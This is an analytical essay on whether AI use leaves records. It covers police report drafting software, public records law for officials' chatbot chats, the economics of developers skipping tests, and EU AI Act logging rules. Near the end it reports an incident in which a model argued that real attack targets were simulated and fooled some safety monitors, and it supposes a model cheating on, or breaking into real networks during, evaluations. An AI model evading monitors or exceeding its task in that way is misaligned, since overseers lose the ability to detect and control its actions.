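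Whether a department can find its AI-written reports can depend on one Draft One setting, which adds a line to each report stating that AI helped to write it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required this line. When EFF asked for its AI-written reports, staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require the line. They replied that they could not produce a list, and closed the request. The Palm Beach figure may be incomplete, since an officer can delete the line before submitting a report.

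Axon had better information about the use of Draft One than its customers did. In August 2024 a Politico reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports. Axon first told the department to look through each officer's log, then said it tracked the reports internally and exported the data itself. An administrator in Frederick wrote to the company: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

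Axon has also compared drafts with finished reports. Its *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025) describes a programme that uses a language model to summarise officers' edits and remove personal details. Departments can leave the programme. Axon can keep the summaries for up to seven years and uses them to improve accuracy. They would be little use to a defendant, who needs to know what an officer changed in a particular report. But they show that Axon considered the edits worth studying while a police chief had no way to examine them.

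Another Axon manager defended the missing drafts by comparing Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF answered that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas Draft One involves two, so the AI's text could count as a separate record. The comparison is reasonable for the officer's later edits, which are ordinary rewriting, but not for the first draft, because it is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed.

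### California's first-draft rule

California's legislators eventually made the same distinction. An early version of their bill, SB 524, would have required police to keep every draft, but the final version requires them to keep only the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

When a police officer uses AI to write all or part of a report, section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The report must name the program and disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a lawyer should not be able to attribute the software's mistakes to the officer.

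EFF noted when Newsom signed the bill that Draft One, as then built, could not comply. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets departments keep the original drafts. It is available only in the United States and is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their retention policies. A department in a state without such a law can leave it off. Axon also announced that its audit trails would show when someone changed the retention settings or deleted a draft. An investigator could then discover, for example, that a department had stopped keeping drafts just after a controversial arrest.

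The table shows what an investigator could later find with the feature off and with it on, in a department that copies reports into another company's system.

| Material | Feature off | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera recording | Available until the department deletes it | The same |
| Details the officer spoke or typed before drafting | Gone, though the log shows whether the officer added any | The same |
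| The AI's first draft | Gone once the tab closes | Available |
| Versions in between | Gone | Gone |
| Finished report | Available | Available |

The second row shows a weakness in the new arrangement. Suppose an officer types that a man reached for his waistband, and Draft One includes this in its narrative. The saved draft would make the claim look like the software's work, although the officer supplied it. An investigator could compare the draft with the audio, but the audio would not capture a silent movement. Departments can even let officers generate a report without a recording.

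The law covers only AI that drafts reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. The section also sets no penalty. A department that keeps reports longer than footage could break the rule by accident, because Axon lets departments delete drafts automatically along with the footage. Axon advises such departments not to use that option.

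Utah requires a disclaimer on AI-written police reports and a signed accuracy check. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept police narratives written with AI. Refusing them avoids the question of whether to keep drafts, provided that officers admit to using the software.

### When a chat becomes a federal record

US federal agencies have no comparable rule for AI drafts. The Federal Records Act requires them to document their decisions. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives sent them a memo on how the act applies to AI, with the central point that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record. The question affects a lot of work. An official put the number of users under the government's bulk AI deals at more than 3.4 million in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

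A prompt or an answer must pass two tests to become a federal record. The agency must have made or received it in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", because of what it shows about the government's work or because its data are useful. To apply these tests, agencies are to consider whether staff relied on the material in a decision, shared it or put it into an agency system. An AI meeting summary, for example, probably becomes a record once someone circulates it. An agency may also decide to keep the prompts staff used to search for documents under FOIA, because it may later have to explain the search to a court.

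Chats that only the AI company holds are less likely to count as records. The National Archives reasons that an agency has not necessarily "received" text that sits on a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, unless someone downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it officially. Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a legal analysis from the University of North Carolina, tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion under North Carolina law. It relies on a 2023 state appeals court ruling against the city of Charlotte, which had argued that survey answers on a contractor's computers were not its records. The court held that the answers were the city's records because it had a contractual right to obtain them. Otherwise, the court wrote, agencies would have "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work".

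Some AI products let each user turn on an audit trail, which saves their queries and the results. If an employee keeps one only as a memory aid, the National Archives regards it as a personal file. An agency may instead log what all its employees do, but that log does not become a federal record just because the agency keeps it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures part of it for an investigation. Agencies need no approval to delete material that is not a record, so they could delete the log before anyone finds a use for it.

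Agencies can also delete many AI records quickly. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for financial or legal obligations. Staff can destroy it when they no longer need it. Staff use an intermediary record to create a later record, and can destroy it as soon as the later one exists. If an official used an AI chat to help write a policy, the agency could therefore often delete the chat on the day the policy was finished.

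There is a sensible case for this leniency, because the National Archives already treats uncirculated rough notes as non-records, and many chatbot queries are no more important than a scribbled reminder. In the agency's first example, an employee with her audit trail switched on asks an AI system some early questions for a policy paper, then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. Those answers are probably not federal records, even though the system saved them, because no government work depended on them.

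In the second example, an agency keeps an audit trail of all its employees' AI use. Its security staff suspect one employee of misusing resources, so they copy that person's trail and use it to investigate. The agency's rules require such material to go into the case file, and the copied trail is now a federal record.

In both examples the system saved the chats, and it is clear whether anyone used them. Neither involves an unsaved answer that shaped a decision.

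### An unsaved answer behind a decision

Suppose a federal grants officer must choose between two rural clinics. With her audit trail off, she describes both applications to a chatbot and asks which is stronger. The answer favors the first clinic because the second has weak finances. She agrees, awards the grant to the first clinic and writes a memo that gives the second clinic's finances as the reason but does not mention the chatbot. The chat disappears when she closes it.

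The officer relied on the answer in an official decision, which is a strong reason to call the answer a federal record. But she never saved it, and the National Archives' list of likely records describes prompts and outputs that staff have captured in an agency system. The answer might still be "appropriate for preservation", a phrase that can cover material outside an agency's existing policies. The agency would be mainly responsible for deciding.

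Even if the chat counted as a record, the agency might not keep it for long. The officer used it to write her memo, so the agency could probably classify it as an intermediary record and delete it once the memo was complete. The memo may well satisfy the duty to document the decision. If the second clinic complained, it could read the official reason but could not discover that the reason came from a chatbot that had misread the clinic's accounts.

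North Carolina's rules may produce a better result. Coates' Canons concludes that when an employee uses a chatbot to choose between two qualified job applicants, the agency may have to keep the exchange as a personnel record. The state's retention schedules let agencies destroy many working papers after final approval, but only if the papers are no longer needed to support the analysis or conclusions in the official record. In the grants case, the chat contains the analysis behind the memo's conclusion, so a similar rule would give the agency a reason to keep it. The rule would not help if the chatbot had never saved the exchange.

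### Who may read the chats that survive

Even when officials keep their chats, the public may not be allowed to see them. In 2025 the Pennsylvania broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, calling the logs personal working papers and internal discussion before a decision. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed in February 2026, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited*. A lawyer for the state's news media association stressed that such chats remain public unless an agency proves an exemption applies.

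WITF received one chat, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on housing reform. The state's later housing plan contained ideas similar to those in the article. Shapiro's office said the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan, which is plausible because housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. But an outsider could not check this without the other chats, which the state did not have to release.

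Kentucky's attorney general reached a similar result in November 2025, when he found that Louisville's government could withhold its employees' ChatGPT logs. His office treated prompts as preliminary, like the first notes for a draft. It treated ChatGPT's answers as preliminary too, because city policy required a person to review and edit AI text before it became final. The decision applied only to that policy. *"Preliminary" by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026) advises agencies to require human review and define AI use as help with drafting if they want to release only final products.

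Human review is good practice whatever its effect on disclosure, but the chat logs may be the best evidence of whether it happened. If an employee pastes a chatbot's answer into a letter without reviewing it, the city has broken the policy that justified withholding the chat, and a requester cannot show this without seeing the chat.

Washington state has been much more open. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) advises agencies that prompts and answers are public records if they relate to public business. Reporters from two public broadcasters obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the state's cities. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that officials had used the chatbot for speeches, policy documents, grant applications and replies to residents' emails. The reporters also found that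 many of the resulting documents lacked the AI label that state guidelines called for. They could hardly have discovered this from the documents alone.

In a more serious case found in one log, a city employee preparing to buy billing software asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would exclude one company "without explicitly saying so", and then for requirements that would favour another. Some of ChatGPT's wording appeared in the published tender, and the favoured company won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. A losing bidder would have seen only technical requirements in the tender. Under Pennsylvania's or Kentucky's approach, the city might have withheld the chat as a working paper.

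Much of the difference in outcomes depends on whether agencies choose to claim an exemption and how broadly the reviewing body reads it. The wording of the laws does not fully explain the difference, since Washington also exempts some discussion that precedes a decision, in terms that Brummett considers similar to Kentucky's. Retention rules also often let agencies destroy working papers early, so calling a chat a working paper can reduce how long it is kept.

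### Peter Kyle's chats

In Britain, the best-known request concerned Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which he led, for his complete chat history. DSIT refused because he had mixed personal and official chats, and separating them in the full data export would exceed the cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. But DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) suggested requesting a plain copy of only his official chats instead.

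A requester asked for exactly that on the day of the refusal, and the department released the chats a month later. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would give him a wide audience, and what words such as "quantum" meant. The chats were harmless, and an official who read about them might conclude either that disclosure was bearable or that switching the history off was better.

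DSIT (2025) refused two later requests. The first was for the official chats of four other ministers in the department. DSIT confirmed that it held relevant material but said checking it would be too burdensome. The second was for the chatbot records of all government ministers, which it rejected on grounds of cost. These refusals may be justified, but they show how poor filing can keep information from the public even if nobody deletes it.

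The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in most of the UK, has since stated in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts and answers produced for work fall under freedom of information law if the public body holds them. If an AI tool keeps past conversations, the body must search the tool when a request covers them. The body should also move official material into its own filing system and set a retention period.

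This closes the gap that the US National Archives left for chats held by an AI company, at least where the tool saves them, but it does not require officials to use a tool that saves chats. In December 2025 the ICO accepted the Home Office's statement that it held no information matching a request about ChatGPT use. The ICO decides such disputes on the balance of probabilities, so a requester who suspects unrecorded use needs some evidence of it, which can be hard to find. In response to a question about Scottish ministers, the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reported that government devices had logged no attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT. Those logs go back only six months and do not cover personal phones.

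### What the released chats contain

*GovChat* (2026) is the first empirical study of officials' chatbot use based on chat logs. Its researchers used public records requests to collect 3,216 conversations from 2023 to 2026, covering 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. Officials often asked for help with office work such as emails, but 651 conversations (20 per cent) involved policy analysis, 508 (16 per cent) involved contracting and another 319 (about 10 per cent) concerned public outreach.

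The researchers found that 19 per cent of the legal citations the chatbots produced were wrong. Staff may have caught some of these mistakes before using the answers, so the error rate in official documents may be lower. The researchers also found that chatbots misstated the law and that officials asked them to make value judgements. These requests matter for accountability because the public expects an official, or someone the official answers to, to make those judgements.

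These findings are strong evidence that officials use chatbots for consequential work, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. A conversation could enter the collection only if the official used a tool that saved it, nobody deleted it and the government released it. The collection contains only state and local conversations, although the study also catalogued chatbot deployments at 53 federal agencies. It also has no conversations from Pennsylvania or Kentucky, where reviewers let governments withhold logs.

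Staff could distort the figures by deleting selected conversations, and the remaining logs would look complete. Suppose a city's staff have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, and in 100 of them an official asks it to make a difficult decision. If staff delete half of those 100 before anyone requests the logs, researchers receive 950 conversations, including 50 of these requests. They would calculate a rate of about 5 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent.

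The error could also be in the opposite direction if cities mostly deleted trivial chats. Officials who know that their logs are public may avoid asking awkward questions, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee did once they expected publication. The Washington employee who tried to exclude a bidder evidently did not expect a reporter to read the request, and a more careful employee could have used a private account.

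## Why might an AI developer prefer not to have records?

An AI developer can avoid creating evidence of a fault in its product by not running the test that would reveal it. An official who deletes a chatbot conversation destroys evidence of something already done, whereas the developer has no bad result to delete and can truthfully say that it knew of no problem. Long before modern AI, economists and legal scholars worked out when avoiding tests benefits a company, mostly with chemicals and consumer goods in mind.

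### The economics of not knowing

A company that expects to pay for harm caused by its product has a reason to look for dangers in it. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how this incentive depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so it gains from any test that costs less than the harm the test is likely to prevent. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so its incentive to test depends on whether courts treat a failure to investigate as carelessness. If courts ask only whether the company responded sensibly to what it knew, it can defend itself by showing that it did not know about the danger.

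That reasoning assumes that victims can prove their case. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that they often can't. A person who falls ill must show that a particular chemical was the cause, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do the necessary research. A manufacturer that doesn't do it weakens future claims against itself. Wagner (2004) similarly argued that existing laws don't require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and impose extra regulation on those that do.

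Someone harmed by an AI system can face the same problem of proof, since often only the developer can rerun the version that caused the harm. The regulatory problem can also arise, because several leading developers have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A bad result can therefore delay a release, and a developer can postpone such a result by testing late or less thoroughly.

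Requiring companies to publish what they learn about risks may discourage them from investigating. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that decide whether to study their products' risks. Mandatory disclosure is better for information that a company already has, because consumers can use it. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, since they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Consumers and companies together may therefore be better off without a disclosure requirement. In the model, this holds both without liability and under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because consumers expect compensation whatever the risk turns out to be.

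The model shows only that a duty to disclose could backfire. Its result for strict liability also depends on the company being able to pay, which it might not be after a very large AI accident. Still, the same logic applies to retention rules. Requiring developers to keep test results is milder than requiring them to publish the results, but a court can demand whatever a developer keeps. If testing stays optional, a retention rule gives a developer worried about liability some reason to test less.

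### A worthwhile test that nobody runs

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The figures here are invented. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a defect, and a test costing $0.5 million would be certain to find it. Repairing the defect would cost $4 million. Leaving it in place would carry a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million loss.

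If the developer skips the test, the expected harm is 20% × 10% × 100, or 2.0. If it tests and repairs any defect it finds, it expects to spend 0.5 + (20% × 4), or 1.3. Testing is worth it for society as a whole, and a developer that always paid for the harm would test.

But patients may not realise that software contributed to their injury, or may be unable to prove it. If a developer that does not test its software pays for the harm only 30 per cent of the time, it expects to pay 30% × 2.0, or 0.6, which is less than half the cost of testing and repairing.

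| What the developer does | Developer expects to pay | Patients expect to lose without compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and repairs | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Skips the test and pays for harm 30% of the time | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Skips the test and pays for harm 65% of the time | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The last row shows the break-even chance of paying, which is 1.3 divided by 2.0, or 65 per cent. Above that, the developer saves money by testing. Fear of losing customers also encourages testing, so a developer with a valuable reputation might test even if few patients could win in court.

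The same figures can explain why a developer would leave a known defect unrecorded. Suppose an engineer finds the defect without running a test. If the engineer writes it up, and the write-up guarantees that any victim will win, leaving the defect in place costs the developer an expected 10% × 100, or 10, so it spends 4 on the repair. If the engineer mentions the defect only in conversation, and the chance of paying stays at 30 per cent, leaving it in place costs an expected 3. The developer saves 1 by having no record and making no repair, while patients face an expected uncompensated loss of 7.

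### Why not punish recorded knowledge more heavily?

Juries tend to be angry with a company whose files show that it knew of a danger, and US courts can add punitive damages to the compensation. The threat of these damages may push companies to act on what they learn, but it can also make them spend more on a repair than the harm it prevents would cost.

Suppose another defect in the same software also costs 4 to repair but has only a 1 per cent chance of causing the loss of 100. The expected harm is 1, so leaving the defect and compensating anyone it hurts would be cheaper than repairing it. But if a jury shown the test report would add 400 in punitive damages, leaving the defect costs the developer an expected 1% × 500, or 5, so it spends 4 to avert an expected harm of 1.

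The developer would also have been better off not testing. Without a report, it would expect to pay 1 for a defect of this kind, even if it compensated every victim in full, but with a report it pays 4. A heavy penalty for recorded knowledge can therefore discourage testing even where ordinary liability works perfectly. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found signs of this problem in experiments with mock jurors, published as *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). The jurors did not treat a company more leniently for having carefully weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

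One weakness of the argument is that the 1 per cent comes from the developer, and a company can underestimate a risk because a low figure suits it. Patients who were never told about the defect also had no chance to avoid it. Punitive damages seem easier to justify when a company hid a serious danger or refused a cheap repair than when it merely knew of a small danger.

The alternative is to make ignorance more expensive, which in the prescription example means raising the chance that a developer that hasn't tested will have to pay from 30 per cent to above 65 per cent. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes liability rules that would require corporations to investigate widespread harms they may be causing but have deliberately avoided learning about. For AI, a court applying such a rule would have to decide which tests a careful developer should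 have run, and good practice in testing changes quickly.

### Ways to leave no record

A developer that wants fewer records has several means available, but outsiders have evidence of only some of them.

| Means | What an investigator loses | Evidence at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not running a test | Any result at all | Documented gaps in testing, but no proof that a developer wanted to avoid the answer |
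| Reporting a result orally | Proof of who knew about it, and when | Possible; no documented case |
| Routing a test through lawyers | The discussion of the result, if it is privileged | Documented in Meta's research on young users, but not for tests of AI models |
| Keeping scores but not transcripts | How the model behaved during the test | Possible; no documented case |
| Disappearing messages | Staff discussion | Alleged at xAI |
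| Zero data retention | The provider's copy of customers' conversations | Documented; developers offer it openly |

In May 2025, after a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no pre-release test specifically for flattery, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left out the test to avoid learning the result. It disclosed the omission itself, which a company trying to hide one would be unlikely to do.

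Companies that have lawyers direct an investigation often receive its findings orally. The closest precedent for AI testing is probably the investigation of data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), an interview study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, found that lawyers who direct such investigations often tell the technical experts not to write a report, in case a court orders its release. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia did order the bank Capital One to hand over an expert report on a breach, even though a law firm had overseen the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. An AI developer could also hire outside testers through a law firm and ask them to present their findings by phone.

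Keeping only scores looks more innocent, since most readers of test results want a score. Suppose a model passes 950 of 1,000 cybersecurity tasks. Readers can't tell from the score whether the 50 failures were harmless mistakes, or whether the model cheated on some of the tasks it passed. If the model broke into a real company's network during one of the tasks, the results might show only an ordinary pass or fail.

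### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering. This covers customers' conversations, not the developer's own tests. In 2025, when business customers connected directly to OpenAI's models, OpenAI kept their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. Customers needed OpenAI's approval to switch to zero data retention.

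A zero-data-retention agreement binds only the developer. A hospital can insist that the developer store nothing and still save every exchange on its own computers, where an investigator could find it. The conversation itself is lost only if the hospital keeps no copy either. Even then, some traces may remain, such as billing data and warnings from automatic safety checks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept the results of those checks for customers with zero data retention.

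Customers have good reasons to ask a developer not to keep records. A law firm has to protect its clients' secrets, and a thief cannot steal text that the developer never stored. The developer benefits too, because no court can make it hand over conversations it does not have. In 2025 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs for a copyright lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention.

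A customer's choice of zero data retention is therefore weak evidence that the customer wants to avoid scrutiny. The choice would be more suspicious if the customer made it for one sensitive use while storing its other AI conversations, or switched off its own logging at the same time.

### The allegations against xAI

The most detailed accusation that an AI developer avoided keeping records comes from a competitor. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that building ChatGPT into the iPhone unlawfully shut out rivals. In a court filing of 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence by using messages that delete themselves.

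OpenAI relied on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the default way to communicate at the company, and that an investor close to Musk had told him to use them as soon as he was hired. He said he discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, and that Musk set those messages to delete themselves within a week. The messages covered xAI's strategy, its finances, and Grok's performance against competing chatbots.

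He also said that executives set shorter timers for more sensitive information and that he did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents. By then xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case, so xAI should have been preserving relevant messages.

This is first-hand testimony under oath, but the witness now works for OpenAI, which benefits if a court believes him. His statement that Musk wanted to ensure that messages did not survive is partly an inference about another person's motives. The shorter timers are a form of selective recording and look suspicious, though a company worried about spies would also want its most sensitive messages to be deleted first. The passages that OpenAI quotes do not mention safety tests, so they are not evidence that xAI hid or avoided bad test results.

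In 2022, during the lawsuit over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware court found it likely that people whose messages Musk had to supply had let Signal automatically delete relevant ones. OpenAI noted this finding in its filing.

xAI's known reply is narrow. OpenAI had asked the plaintiffs to admit or deny that their staff had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. By OpenAI's account, they first refused to answer, saying that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December 2025 they denied it on the ground that they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI objected that nobody would be aware of messages that had already disappeared.

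OpenAI asked the judge to bar xAI from using disappearing messages for business, appoint a neutral expert to investigate, and consider penalties afterwards. No court appears to have ruled on whether xAI destroyed evidence. In May a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to produce relevant material from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, and to finish handing over his texts and XChat messages by 3 June. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) did not address the alleged destruction.

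OpenAI claimed that by late May the plaintiffs had supplied ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). X replied that Musk himself was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). X said OpenAI should ask Tesla and SpaceX directly for their emails. A district judge rejected that objection in early June, as *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

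The plaintiffs resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026, but their case against OpenAI continues (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, which uses the companies' current names). The court could therefore still rule on the messages.

### New York's missing bias audits

Companies that use AI can also gain from not having a test result. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must post a summary of the results online.

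The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. An employer that posts 0.75 gives every rejected woman useful evidence, while one that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so if the city noticed, the fines could add up.

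In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted their audits.

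Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some might not use such a tool. The law also applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer had nothing to audit, skipped the audit, or withheld an unfavourable one.

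The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants would know to complain, since they may never learn that software ranked them.

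These findings fit the economic argument well, because posting an audit could be costly and omitting it cost almost nothing. They do not prove that employers made that calculation, since some may not have known about the law or may have believed it did not cover them.

### The disputed Tesla crash data

Tesla's cars automatically record a lot of data, so the dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla* was about whether the company had hidden a record. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

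The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data the car had captured around the time of the crash. Tesla said for years that it could not find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers.

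The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had meant to hide anything. Tesla could also point out that the data partly helped its defence, since the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the software had detected obstacles ahead and failed to respond properly.

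In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The award was for the crash, not for how Tesla handled the data. Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that talk of hidden data had unfairly turned the jury against it. If that is right, Tesla was harmed more by the missing file than it would have been by the file's contents.

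The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because the car had left traces on a chip. If Tesla had designed the car to save nothing, they would have had no file to look for, and spoliation law would not have helped them. But Tesla uses data from its cars to improve its software, so a car that recorded nothing would have been less useful to the company.

### Why developers keep records anyway

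Other AI developers have similar commercial reasons to keep records. Engineers need logs to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file or why a new version performs worse than the last. Conversations are also valuable training material. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that if consumers let it train on their chats, it would keep those chats for five years instead of the usual 30 days.

Stored conversations help developers catch abuse. A single request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from the network's owner, but similar requests aimed at dozens of organisations look like an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic's staff spent ten days mapping the operation after detecting it, which would have been very hard without a record of the accounts'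 earlier activity. Under zero data retention, a provider can still screen each request, but its investigators have far fewer records to examine.

Records can also protect a developer in court. A company accused of negligence needs to show what it tested, what it found and how it responded. If a user claims that a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the developer may be able to disprove the claim with a saved conversation. Without records, it must rely on the jury's trust or on the other side failing to prove its case. A developer's preference for keeping records therefore depends partly on whether it expects them to clear it.

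Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows that keeping transcripts can both help and harm a developer. Rerunning the Mythos 5 attack from its stored transcript led the company to withdraw its first, more flattering explanation of the break-ins.

Keeping the transcript gave Anthropic a real attack on which to test its monitors. The company could have invented an attack, but it had not expected a model to argue that real targets were simulated, and that argument fooled some of the monitors. Scores alone would not have preserved it. Searching other stored transcripts also gave Anthropic some grounds for saying that it had found no other incident as serious, which it could not have said if it had deleted them.

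Keeping the transcripts was not enough, since nobody examined the January transcript for months. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could keep every transcript and have a reputation for good record-keeping without reading any of them.

Some records are also more useful to a developer than others. Engineers can hardly do their work without recent activity logs and test results, so discarding those would soon disrupt the developer's work. The developer loses much less if managers discuss a worrying result by phone and nobody notes who decided to release the model anyway. Commercial incentives are therefore more likely to lead developers to keep evidence of what a model did than evidence of what the people in charge knew about it.

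## Which records must AI developers and deployers keep?

Legislators could require the records that developers have least reason to keep, such as notes of what managers knew. Most of the AI-specific rules they have passed cover automatic logs or test summaries instead. The most detailed of these rules, in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027.

### Logs and test documents under the EU AI Act

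The AI Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan and assisting the police. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the "provider", which is usually the developer but can also be a company that sells another firm's system under its own name.

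Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system, help the developer monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which events these are.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a police watchlist. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. An investigator could therefore study a false match, but if the software failed to recognise a wanted person, the log might contain no image of them, because the rule covers only input that led to a match.

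Article 12 requires developers to build a logging function. Article 19 requires them to keep the resulting logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Other laws can change the period, including EU privacy law, which limits bulk storage of personal data.

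None of these articles expressly requires a deployer to switch logging on. But deployers must follow the developer's instructions for use, which should explain how to collect the logs. A deployer that turned logging off could therefore still break the law, depending on how the developer had worded the instructions.

Article 18, which covers documents instead of logs, requires developers to keep the technical documentation of a high-risk system for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because the documentation must exist before the system is sold, developers must create evaluation records as well as keep them. They must also document how they divide responsibility among managers and staff. An investigator could learn from this who was supposed to approve a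 release, but not necessarily what anyone told that person about a worrying result.

After a serious incident, such as a death, the developer must notify the authorities and investigate. Before notifying them, the developer may not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes (Article 73(6)). This protects the version that investigators may need to rerun. The provision does not mention logs, but a developer that deleted them would probably breach its duty to cooperate.

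### A later start and an exemption for older systems

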